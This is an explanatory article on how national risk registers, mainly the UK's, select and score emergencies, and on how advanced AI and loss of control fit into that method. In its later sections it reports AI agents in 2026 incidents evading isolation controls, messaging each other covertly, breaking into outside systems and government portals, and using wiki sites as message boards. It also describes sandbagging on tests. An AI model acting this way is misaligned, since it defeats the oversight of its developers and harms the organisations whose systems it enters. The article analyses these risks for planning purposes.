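# How national risk assessments have changed across editions, and where advanced AI fits in them

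## What a national risk assessment is and how an edition is produced

A national risk assessment is a recurring exercise in which a government identifies, describes and scores the emergencies that could harm the whole country. For each emergency, such as a river flood, an epidemic or a bomb in a crowded place, officials estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The scores help them decide what the state should prepare for. The resulting list is called a risk register, and many governments publish a shortened version. Each completed and dated round of the exercise is an edition. Comparing editions shows what officials thought worth planning for in a given year and how their way of judging it changed.

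The United Kingdom has the fullest public record. Its classified assessment is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), first appeared in 2008. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

In the foreword to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, named artificial intelligence as a technology that was transforming the world and bringing risks as well as opportunities. Three years later, the public register still appears to have no entry for an AI accident or for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Neither is in the key to the numbered risks in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) or among the risks added in 2026. The Cabinet Office's press notice, *Risk of democratic interference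 added to National Risk Register* (2026), gives the number of new risks as seven, but that notice and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) together list eight, including cyber attacks on water companies and police systems, a mass digital outage and interference in elections.

In the guide, officials give AI as an example of a chronic risk, a continuing problem that weakens a country over years, and they assess such risks separately. Before the 2026 edition appeared, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether it would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, he said that AI already featured in the separate analysis of chronic risks. He also pointed to an AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss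 of control. The main public register seems to leave it out, partly because of how officials build an edition.

### Purpose, readers and the two versions

The Cabinet Office says the register is a tool for planning and is not meant to predict events. An emergency planner in a county council can look up river flooding and find out how large a flood to plan for, which services might fail and what kinds of response the county would need. The UK government wrote the 2023 edition for planners like this, businesses (especially those that run power, water and other critical infrastructure), voluntary organisations, and academics who might challenge the contents. It did not write the document for the general public, and gives households simpler advice on a separate website.

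The government produces two versions of the assessment because much of what planners need to know would also help an attacker or damage a named company if published. Government departments use the classified version, the NSRA, as do local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and other responders in each part of England and Wales. The government publishes what it can in the other version because firms and charities also have to prepare, and most of their staff cannot read classified papers.

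Until 2020, the government's public register had a different structure from the classified assessment. In 2023 the government matched the register to the classified assessment's structure, content and method for the first time, and declassified more than it ever had. It still withholds some material for national security or commercial confidentiality. Where a separate score would reveal too much, officials merge several risks into one and plot the average, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains. The 2025 edition, for example, uses a single number for conventional attacks on several kinds of infrastructure.

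A danger missing from the public register may therefore still be in the classified one, and a minister would be unlikely to say so in a written answer. Jarvis's reply does not rule this out. But Jarvis did mention the chronic analysis and the technology department's own list, which suggests that the government has so far chosen to handle AI mostly outside the register of emergencies.

### From proposal to plan

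One of the entries added in 2026, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, makes a convenient example of the steps.

The process starts with a proposal. Officials consult departments, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, government scientists and outside experts on what the assessment should include. Britain gives each subject a lead department, which must identify the serious risks in its field and make sure that someone has planned for them, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The department or agency that takes on a risk is called its risk owner. The guide gives reported cyber attacks on the water sector as the reason for the new water entry.

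Officials then choose which risks to include. Each must threaten substantial harm at national level, and the government aims for a representative range of emergencies rather than a complete list. In the method chapters of the 2023 and 2025 editions, it explains whom it consults, but not which committee makes the final selection or which risks that committee has rejected. This step is the least documented, and it may matter most for understanding why loss of control has no public entry.

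Once a risk is included, its owner writes a scenario, which is a short account of one particular emergency with a cause, a scale and a duration. Britain uses the reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors have excluded highly unlikely variations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the scenario for the water entry, in which an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer see or control what its systems are doing. A large population loses water and wastewater services, some people die, and recovery takes months. The rest of the process concerns only this version of the risk.

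The owner scores the scenario for likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within two years for deliberate attacks, or within five years for everything else. Officials convert that percentage to a score from 1 to 5. For impact, they rate seven broad kinds of harm, from deaths to damaged foreign relations, and combine the ratings into another score from 1 to 5. They gave the water attack a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, the middle of the scale.

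Experts from universities, industry, charities and government review the owner's work. For the assessment behind the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office set up some groups for themes such as cyber attacks, others for kinds of impact, and one for effects on vulnerable people. More recently, each group has had an independent chair. The reviewers add or correct information, point out uncertainty, sort out inconsistent impact scores and note long-term trends. They do this for entries that owners have already submitted, so an expert who thinks a danger is missing has to persuade officials earlier, while they are still consulting on the list.

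The scores determine where a risk sits on the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The matrix shows, for example, that the government rates a pandemic (likelihood 4, impact 5) well above a rail accident. A risk needs both scores to appear on the matrix, so a threat is hard to place if nobody knows how to estimate its likelihood. Assessors record how confident they are in each score, and in the individual entries they show the uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point. The 2026 edition of the register contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

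Planning is the last stage and the purpose of the earlier ones. The government turns the scenarios into planning assumptions and measures its readiness against them in an internal review, the National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 the review covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team was assigned to challenge its conclusions. Local forums write risk registers for their own areas, and the Welsh Government adapts the national risks to conditions in Wales. Officials also prepare for common consequences, which are effects that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or loss of power. A threat without an entry can still benefit from these general preparations, but it has no scenario of its own, and nobody tests the country's plans against it specifically.

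### The British editions so far

An edition can be published long after the assessment behind it was finished. Officials completed the work for the August 2023 register in autumn 2022, drawing on hundreds of experts and some 25,000 pieces of data. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public attention, at the end of that November. By the time the register came out, ministers were preparing an international summit on AI safety. The list of risks dated from the year before, which may be why AI appears in the foreword and in a passage on chronic risks but has no scored entry. Timing cannot explain how the 2025 and 2026 editions treat AI.

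The government has since tried to shorten the delay. Owners now reassess risks on a rolling basis, so each edition records an assessment that continues to be updated after publication. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published in January 2025, was the first public edition to draw on the new process.

| Edition | Point of method |
|---|---|
| 2008 | First public register, with a structure separate from the classified assessment |
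| 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2017 | Separate structure continues; the pandemic scenario assumes an illness like influenza |
| 2020 | Last edition to list chronic risks alongside emergencies |
| August 2023 | Follows the classified assessment directly; covers only emergencies; looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards |
| January 2025 | First edition to draw on rolling reassessment |
| July 2026 | First edition since the government published its separate analysis of chronic risks; owners must show how those risks, AI included, affect emergencies |

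The separate document in the last row, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 long-term risks in seven themes. The requirement on owners means the register can take account of AI without having an entry for it. For example, whoever assesses a cyber attack on a hospital must now consider how AI affects that risk.

Other governments do similar work in different forms. In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes prepares the national assessment for ministers. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection publishes a national risk report with a dossier on each hazard. Norway's civil protection directorate publishes analyses of serious crisis scenarios. The German federal government studies a few scenarios in depth and reports on them to parliament. The United States published findings from a Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2011 and has since run national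 assessments through its emergency management agency. Australian states and territories assess their emergency risks under shared national guidelines. China surveyed natural-disaster risks across the country between 2020 and 2022 and organises its response through a national emergency plan.

### Three kinds of AI threat

Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems, including those that act with little supervision. It could cause a national emergency through misuse, the failure of systems that society depends on, or loss of control. A real incident might combine these, but each poses different problems for a risk assessor.

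Misuse looks the most familiar, since the register already has many entries for attacks. Assessors weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. AI changes both capability and vulnerability. Officials note in the guide to the 2026 edition that it can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry. Terrorism assessments rely on what intelligence agencies know about particular groups and their skills, and that knowledge is less useful if software can supply the skills to people nobody was watching. Past attacks are also a poor guide when capability rises quickly. In *Cyber chief*, a warning from late 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period over which the register assesses malicious risks.

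The register divides cyber attacks by target, so health, transport, water and policing each have an entry, often with a different owner. If AI makes all of these attacks easier, the change is spread across a dozen separate judgements. Each owner may raise a score slightly or leave it alone, and no single entry will show the total increase in risk from AI.

Systems that society depends on can fail without being attacked. A hospital network, a bank or a power company might rely on an AI system that stops working or starts giving bad answers. The nearest existing entry is "digital resilience failure", which the government added in 2026 after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 that began with the security firm CrowdStrike. Even with that recent precedent, the estimates are very wide. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1 per cent to above 25 per cent and an impact from moderate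 to catastrophic, so each range covers three of the five steps on its scale. Flood assessors can consult decades of river levels, but nobody has decades of data on a society that runs on AI, and dependence on AI grows from one edition to the next.

AI may also fail while appearing to work. A system that makes subtly wrong decisions about loans, diagnoses or electricity loads could do a lot of harm before anyone declared an incident. The register covers discrete events that call for an emergency response. A computer network crash has an obvious starting time, but it may be hard to say when this kind of failure began. If several sectors use the same model, one fault would also reach all of them at once, whereas the register assigns each sector's failures to a separate owner.

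Loss of control fits the method worst. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a set of measures announced on 12 October, defines the risk as arising where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. Assessors must first class each risk as malicious or non-malicious, because the class determines the time period and how they estimate likelihood. An AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it fits neither class well. There may be no human attacker whose intent an intelligence analyst could judge, but it isn't quite an accident like a burst dam either, since the system may react to attempts to stop it. There is also no past national emergency of this kind to count from, so any percentage would have to come from theory, laboratory tests, smaller incidents and expert opinion.

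Speed is a further difficulty. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It has asked the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced models, to help work out how to respond. That work was under way within three months of the 2026 register's publication, although the public register appears to contain no scenario, score or owner for such an emergency.

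## Which risks are let in: thresholds of plausibility, evidence and harm

The British government's published account of how officials choose risks is incomplete, but internal guidance for the classified assessment supplies much of what is missing. The Cabinet Office disclosed this guidance to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which released it as evidence. The guidance gives the minimum likelihood a risk needed for inclusion, the kinds of evidence that counted and the reasons for excluding a risk.

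### The British entry rules

The rules most likely governed the 2019 assessment, since the Inquiry numbered them immediately before the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019). They also cover chronic risks and use a two-year period for every risk, unlike the public register since 2023. By June 2025 the UK Government was describing the NSRA as its account of "the most serious acute risks". No later version of the thresholds appears to be public, so it is unclear how many still apply.

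A risk first had to either meet the definition of a civil emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning, or pose some other serious threat to national security.

A risk also had to have a credible possibility of occurring within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it.

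One chance in 100,000 is a very low threshold, and the guidance's list of reasons for excluding a risk wrongly gives it as 0.00001 per cent instead of 0.001 per cent. The printed figure equals 1 in 10 million, so an official who used it would admit risks up to a hundred times less likely than the rule intended. The guidance is also inconsistent about the period, which is the next year in one passage and "the next one to two years" in another. A constant yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 comes to about 1 in 50,000 over two years.

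The harm had to be considerable and pose a major challenge to responders. Owners rated each risk from 0 to 5 on a range of indicators, and a risk that scored zero in several categories was unlikely to be included. Finally, the risk had to add something to the list. Officials wanted generic scenarios that could represent a family of emergencies, and they tried to avoid including several with very similar consequences.

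A department that wanted a new entry wrote a rationale and cited its sources. It could draw on emergencies or exercises in Britain or abroad, on new research, or on a change such as an attacker gaining new skills. The cross-government Risk Assessment Steering Group, chaired by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated emergency planning), then discussed the proposal. The group considered whether the scenario had consequences that no other entry captured, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would probably sit on the matrix.

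Proposals that fell short became "risks under review", which officials would reconsider later. There were five possible reasons:

- The impact would not be enough to challenge central government.
- The chance of the scenario was below 1 in 100,000.
- A more likely risk had a similar impact.
- The description was too specific for officials to complete parts of the assessment.
- There was not enough evidence to assess the risk.

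Officials may leave a risk out of a national assessment because they judge it too unlikely, or because they lack the evidence to judge it. In the second case, the risk could still be large.

### How much harm counts in the United States

For the first Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA), led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2011, American officials set numerical thresholds of harm by type of event. In the terms of reference, DHS's *Strategic National-level Risk Assessment (SNRA)*, planners expected the events to be "generally catastrophic in nature", but they settled on much lower thresholds.

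According to DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), an earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire counted as a national event once direct economic losses passed $100 million. A dam failure counted if it killed one person. Accidental food contamination counted if it hospitalized 100 people and required a response from several states. A cyber attack on data counted if it caused $1 billion in losses, but one with physical effects counted if it caused just one death or $100 million in losses.

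Some events had no minimum, because even a small one, such as a "dirty bomb" that scattered radioactive material but killed nobody, might shock the whole country. DHS also refused to convert deaths into dollars, so it had no common scale for comparing a fatal dam failure with an expensive flood.

The published *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Findings* (2015) contains no minimum likelihood for including an event. Officials set a level of harm for each type of event, then estimated how often an event at least that harmful would happen. For floods costing more than $100 million, the best estimate was four a year.

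In that second edition, officials added droughts and winter storms but set the threshold at $1 billion, because the country has several of each every year that cost hundreds of millions. They set the same threshold for space weather, which had none in 2011. The government completed the 2015 edition but did not publish it, and the campaign group PEER sued to obtain it. In *SNRA FAQ* (2019), the edition's technical lead complained that the assessment had been "buried in DHS for seven years".

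AI researchers have since borrowed one of the 2011 thresholds. The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, is meant to help policymakers distinguish a minor AI failure from a national emergency. It takes the $1 billion threshold for a cyber attack on data and adjusts it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. An AI incident below that line is a "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. An incident above it is "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

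The grades matter because official definitions differ on whether small failures count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include this case. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control, which excludes it. Stix and colleagues worry that without agreed grades, officials will raise the alarm over small failures and people will dismiss the larger danger as speculation.

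The researchers' threshold is rough. They chose the highest economic threshold on the American list, and the $100 million that DHS used for floods would class more AI incidents as national events. A threshold set only in dollars also drops the American rule that a single death can be enough. Few published scenarios are detailed enough to test it. In 130 works, the researchers found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its cost. The least costly came to about $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold, and four ended in human extinction. Hardly anyone seems to have described in detail the cases near the threshold, which a government would find hardest to classify.

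### Three AI threats under the British rules

The table applies the British rules to one example of each kind of AI threat. In the misuse case, criminals use AI agents to shut down the computer networks of several hospitals. In the system-failure case, a faulty update disables an AI tool that many hospitals use to decide which emergency patients to treat first. In the loss-of-control case, AI agents escape from a company's test, copy themselves onto rented computers and disrupt public services while engineers try to remove them.

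| Rule | Misuse | System failure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right type of risk | Passes | Passes if it disrupts care widely | Passes |
| Credible within two years | Passes on intent, capability and vulnerability | Passes on likelihood, given recent IT outages | Stalls: no human attacker, and no agreed basis for a number |
| Enough harm | Passes | Depends on how well staff can manage without the tool | Passes |
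| Not already represented | Stalls: existing entry for cyber attacks on health | Stalls if sudden, passes if gradual | Probably passes, because the cause keeps acting during the response |
| Enough detail and evidence to assess | Passes | Uncertain: little data on dependence | Stalls |

The hospital attack does not get its own entry only because a similar one exists. Patients suffer much the same harm whether a person or an AI agent carries out the intrusion. The steering group could still have accepted a separate entry if AI made the attack much more likely, but raising the existing entry's score would have been simpler.

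There is a stronger case for giving a simultaneous attack on hospitals, banks and power companies its own entry, and AI may make attacks on that scale easier. Under the disclosed rules, however, officials scored only single events and described in words how risks were connected. The 2026 register includes linked scenarios, so this may now be less of an obstacle.

The failed update would probably fall under the "digital resilience failure" entry. If the tool instead kept working but ranked some patients slightly wrongly for months, no existing entry would describe the problem well. The 2019 rules would have allowed officials to treat it as a chronic risk and describe the scenario as an increase in harm over a stated period. Now it would probably go to the separate analysis of chronic risks.

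Loss of control over AI is the hardest risk to support with evidence. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, spoke in October 2025 of future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He added that AI may never "mean" people harm, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. Because the rule for attacks requires a perpetrator with intent, loss of control without one has to qualify on likelihood.

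The likelihood threshold should be easy to meet, since many specialists would put the chance well above 1 in 100,000 a year, but officials would have to decide whether expert opinion counts as evidence. The Lords briefing described experts as divided over when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control would become a significant risk. Given that disagreement, an official could reasonably conclude that there was too little evidence to assess the threat, and place it under review instead. No public record appears to show whether this happened.

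### When the evidence would be the disaster

There is a serious objection to any rule of this kind:

1. A register is supposed to help the state prepare before an emergency happens.
2. A risk can enter the register only when there is evidence that it could happen soon.
3. For some threats, nothing short of the emergency itself would provide that evidence.
4. For those threats, the register can prompt preparation only after it is too late.

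If the country could not recover from the emergency, officials would also have no later edition in which to correct the mistake.

The first premise matches the government's account of what the register is for. The second is true only if "evidence" is read broadly, since the British rules also accept research, exercises and emergencies abroad. A risk does not need a precedent either. DHS included nuclear terrorism in 2011, although no terrorist group has ever detonated a nuclear weapon, and its analysts estimated the frequency of such attacks mainly by asking experts.

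The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which holds for fewer threats than it might seem. Many disasters have smaller versions or near misses that people can study first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as any event that caused harm or could have, and compares nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries.

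The premise is strongest where early signs could mislead. The House of Lords Library describes "sandbagging", in which an AI system hides what it can do by doing badly on tests. A system that did this well would produce reassuring evidence until the emergency began.

American officials accepted part of the objection. DHS warned in 2011 that where it relied on historical data, it might have missed the risk from rare but very harmful events, especially technological accidents. The draft technical appendix to the 2015 edition includes a passage headed "Significant Risks May Be Masked By Limited Data".

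Still, without a test of evidence, a register could fill with speculation, because anyone can describe a catastrophe. Every entry needs an owner, a scenario and reviewers, and takes up planners' time that could go to floods or pandemics. An invented probability can also mislead, because the matrix presents it in the same way as estimates based on decades of records. McCallum mentioned the risk of "hype and scaremongering" when he raised the subject of autonomous AI.

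This is a good reason to require evidence before scoring a threat, but a weaker reason to leave the threat off the list. The 2015 American edition shows that officials can separate the two decisions. They put threats that mattered but lacked data in a separate table, where they described them without ranking them against the rest. They moved cyber attack there from the scored list, and included emerging infectious diseases other than influenza almost five years before Covid-19. AI was missing from both this table and the longer-term trends that officials picked out, such as food and water insecurity.

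The same officials recorded expert disagreement about severe solar storms. Some specialists thought such a storm would shut down the electric grid for days, and others thought large parts would be down for months or years. The officials presented the two views as alternative best estimates instead of averaging them.

Because DHS listed these threats without scoring them, it could not tell planners how they compared with the others, but it did at least record them. Britain's "under review" category could also serve as a record, but the government does not appear to publish its contents, so outside experts cannot see which threats are under review or what evidence would get one admitted.

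### Whether the 2026 incidents are enough

The House of Lords Library reported in its January 2026 briefing that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. That statement soon needed qualifying, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described how the company's own agents had got round controls meant to isolate them.

From May, agents in training found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, agents looking for the test answers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data there, and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the earlier activity in late May, but the people leading the response to a related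 fault in early July did not realise what it meant. The company's monitoring flagged the intrusion on 19 July. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and called the incident a "warning shot".

The targets also included a government system. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened in June, but the Australian government revealed it only in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

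By mid-October OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents, dating from January to 6 October, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, which OpenAI classed as critical, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

These cases are good evidence of capability and vulnerability. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, which suggests the danger falls within a two-year period. The cases don't show intent in the sense the British rule requires, because the agents were trying to complete tasks or pass tests and nobody had told them to attack these targets.

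If 19 incidents like these, and no others, happened every year, each would need less than about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of becoming a national emergency for the yearly likelihood of such an emergency to stay below the 1 in 100,000 threshold. It is hard to see what evidence could support so small a figure. This rough calculation treats the incidents as alike, and many happened in tests with weaker safeguards than OpenAI now uses. The emergency would also have to reach Britain. Even so, correcting for all this would have to lower the estimate a great deal to bring the risk below the threshold.

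None of the incidents came close to a national emergency. OpenAI began stopping the July tests on the day its monitoring raised the alarm, and nothing in the published accounts suggests losses near $1.4 billion. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the incidents look like deviations. But the British rule on harm applies to the scenario, and the incidents used as evidence for it can be less severe. For example, reported attacks were enough to justify adding the water entry, although its scenario includes deaths.

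The incidents therefore seem to be enough evidence to include a moderate scenario, in which agents break into several organisations and disrupt services before their developer notices. For that scenario, lack of evidence is no longer a convincing reason to leave loss of control under review. The incidents are much weaker evidence for a scenario in which nobody can ever stop the system. Officials would still have to decide whether the moderate scenario differs enough from an ordinary cyber attack to need its own entry. The best argument that it does is that there may be no attacker to deter or arrest, and that the agents may be running on the systems of a company that does not know they have escaped.

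Officials would also be relying on evidence that companies choose to release. In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents that had happened in June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. In another case, agents took over wiki sites and used them as message boards. OpenAI confirmed this only after journalists had exposed it (Nolan, 2026), and then said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that evaluators compiled and graded by severity, drew mostly on public reports and could not rule out much more severe cases that companies had missed or kept to themselves. A year with few publicly reported incidents would therefore be weak grounds for taking loss of control off a register.

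## The reasonable worst-case scenario and what the Covid-19 pandemic did to it

If British officials added loss of control to the register, they would next have to describe one version of it, the reasonable worst-case scenario, in enough detail to score. Officials had used this method on pandemics, a danger with a long history, for some fifteen years before Covid-19 exposed its weaknesses.

### One version of each danger

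In internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked each risk owner for "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". Owners had to support it with intelligence reports, datasets, past events or similar material. They also had to discard highly unlikely variations, but they could decide how unlikely a scenario to choose as long as it met the minimum likelihood for entry. One department might choose a once-in-a-century event and another something far rarer.

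In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario was more severe than the most likely case but less severe than the worst imaginable one. The Cabinet Office based it on a pandemic like that of 1918 and noted that milder ones were more likely. But a new virus might be both very contagious and very deadly, and officials accepted that "significantly more serious" pandemics were possible.

Planners have to read the scenario as a guide to the scale and type of trouble they should be ready for, but people easily mistake it for a forecast. Dame Deirdre Hine raised this concern in 2010, after reviewing Britain's response to swine flu. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which sets out lessons from an outside review of the 2019 method, points out that a detailed scenario may be almost certain never to happen exactly as written.

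Officials wanted one scenario per risk so that they could compare risks. If the owner of the flooding risk described an ordinary flood and the owner of the pandemic risk described a severe pandemic, their positions on the matrix would reflect the choice of scenario more than the relative danger. Asking every owner for the worst plausible version makes the entries comparable, and using only one version gives each risk a single point on the matrix.

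Using one version to represent a risk can hide the others. The Cabinet Office acknowledged this in 2019 with the example of exotic animal diseases, which shared a single point on the matrix. A bad outbreak of foot and mouth disease might be unlikely, but an outbreak of at least one of the many such diseases was much more likely.

### Two disease entries with a gap between them

Pandemic influenza ranked as the UK's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19. A second, much smaller entry covered emerging infectious diseases. The table combines details from the 2019 assessment with figures from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, the *Module 1 report* of July 2024, which examined how well the country had prepared.

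| 2019 assumption | Influenza-type pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | The 1918 pandemic | The SARS outbreak of 2002–03 |
| Casualties short of death | 32.8 million, half the population | 2,000 |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Response | No countermeasures | Contact tracing controls the outbreak |
| Impact score | 5 | 3 |

The figures had changed little since 2014, when officials assumed 750,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from an emerging disease. They expected a plan for influenza to work for most diseases that spread through the air. This was partly reasonable, because any such disease can spread fast and is hard to counter at the start. Experts across the West also considered influenza the greatest large-scale threat to health.

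The assumptions in the row on response account for some of the 4,100-fold difference in deaths. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. In the other scenario, they assumed that infection control and contact tracing would work. Although the same department owned both entries, it had not described them on the common footing that the method was meant to provide.

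Officials did mark the entry for emerging diseases as low confidence, and said they did not know whether another airborne pathogen would cause outbreaks like the earlier ones. In 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advises the government, had said that an outbreak about the size of the earlier ones was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The health department still based its scenario on SARS alone, so in practice it planned for small outbreaks and left out the larger ones that the committee could not estimate.

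Covid-19 was caused by the kind of virus described in the second entry, but it spread on the scale described in the first. It killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far fewer than in the influenza scenario, though lockdowns and later vaccines had reduced the number of deaths. Officials had therefore planned for a large enough emergency, but they lacked the means a different scenario would have called for, such as mass testing, tracing and isolation. They also had no assessment of what a lockdown would do. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic capabilities noted that lockdown partly explained a 25 per cent fall in GDP between February and April 2020. It called the absence of measures like lockdown from the risk assessments a significant gap.

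### What the Inquiry found

The Inquiry thought it reasonable to have one entry for influenza and another for a smaller outbreak. In its view, the "fundamental error" was having no scenario for a new pathogen other than influenza that reached pandemic scale. It held the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat responsible for this omission. It rejected the claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do.

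It also found that officials had planned to cope with mass illness and had given too little thought to preventing it. This was partly because their influenza scenario included no countermeasures, so planning started from half the country falling ill. Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, called this a failure of "doctrine". Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only partly agreed, because a government also needs a plan for when everything else has failed. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had already told the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the assessment unevenly for prevention, and he raised the matter with officials twice in 2014.

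Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the best defence of the single scenario. She told the Inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her team did not realistically have the capacity. The 2019 assessment covered more than 130 risks, so this is a reasonable argument against writing several scenarios for each of them, but it is less persuasive for the pandemic risk, which had topped the list for over a decade.

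The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider prevention, and fully analyse how emergencies combine. In its reply, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario alone. It said that its guidance already required departments to write several scenarios, and that the classified assessment presents versions separately when they need very different plans. But it kept the single scenario as "the appropriate benchmark" for building general response capabilities.

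### The engineers' review

Engineers had come to a similar view three years before the Inquiry. In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 method. The questions, reproduced in the Academy's *NSRA Methodology Review*, were central to the pandemic problem: whether the assessment should use one scenario per risk or several, whether it should show each scenario both before and after countermeasures, and how officials could analyse emergencies that trigger or worsen one another.

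The Academy delivered 13 recommendations that September. The table gives those that bear most on scenarios, with the government's action on each so far.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Write a range of scenarios for each risk | Partly adopted: departments write several, but one remains the benchmark |
| Set priorities by impact and preparedness, with less weight on likelihood | Not yet adopted: likelihood is still half of the matrix |
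| Map how risks and responses depend on one another | Partly adopted: officials added an analysis of linked risks in 2023 |
| Assess chronic risks separately | Adopted |
| Review risks as often as each one needs | Adopted through rolling reassessment |
| Test an alternative method on one risk with many variations | Promised by 2026 |

The last and most radical recommendation was an alternative method in which officials would plot impact against preparedness, so a severe danger that the country was badly equipped to handle would stand out however uncertain its likelihood. This would suit loss of control, which has no agreed probability. It would also have helped with the gap between the two disease entries, because a planner working through variations would have asked what happens when contact tracing fails. In June 2025 the UK Government said it had started work on a pilot with the Academy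 and was setting up a group of academics and industry experts to advise on it. No results appear to be public.

### From influenza to "disease X"

The clearest change came in the 2022 assessment, pages of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also released. Officials replaced the influenza entry with a general pandemic whose route of transmission they left open. The scenario assumes that half the population falls ill, and that 4 per cent of those people need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die. In a country of about 67 million, that means 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. Officials listed three variations: a new coronavirus, a new enterovirus (the group that includes polio) and a new sexually transmitted infection.

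They also rewrote the smaller entry. In the new version, up to ten infected people arrive from abroad, up to 2,000 people catch the disease and a quarter of them die. Public health staff may have to trace 200,000 contacts, and if they fail to contain the outbreak, the pandemic entry applies. This closes the earlier gap between the two scenarios. The number of animal disease scenarios rose from one to four, which dealt with part of the problem the Cabinet Office had described in 2019.

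The old approach lingered in places. In the 2023 public register, the Cabinet Office described "an unmitigated respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", an odd phrase, since respiratory spread is itself a route. In the guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government uses "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen. Although its description of the cause has changed, the government still assumes that half the population falls ill, as officials did in 2014, while noting that the true share could be higher or lower.

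Scenarios are more varied at the agency level. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) wrote a separate worst-case scenario for each hazard in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), covering seven themes that include respiratory, gastrointestinal and insect-borne disease. According to the government's reply to the Inquiry, some of UKHSA's planning assumptions also include countermeasures, which the main pandemic scenario still leaves out.

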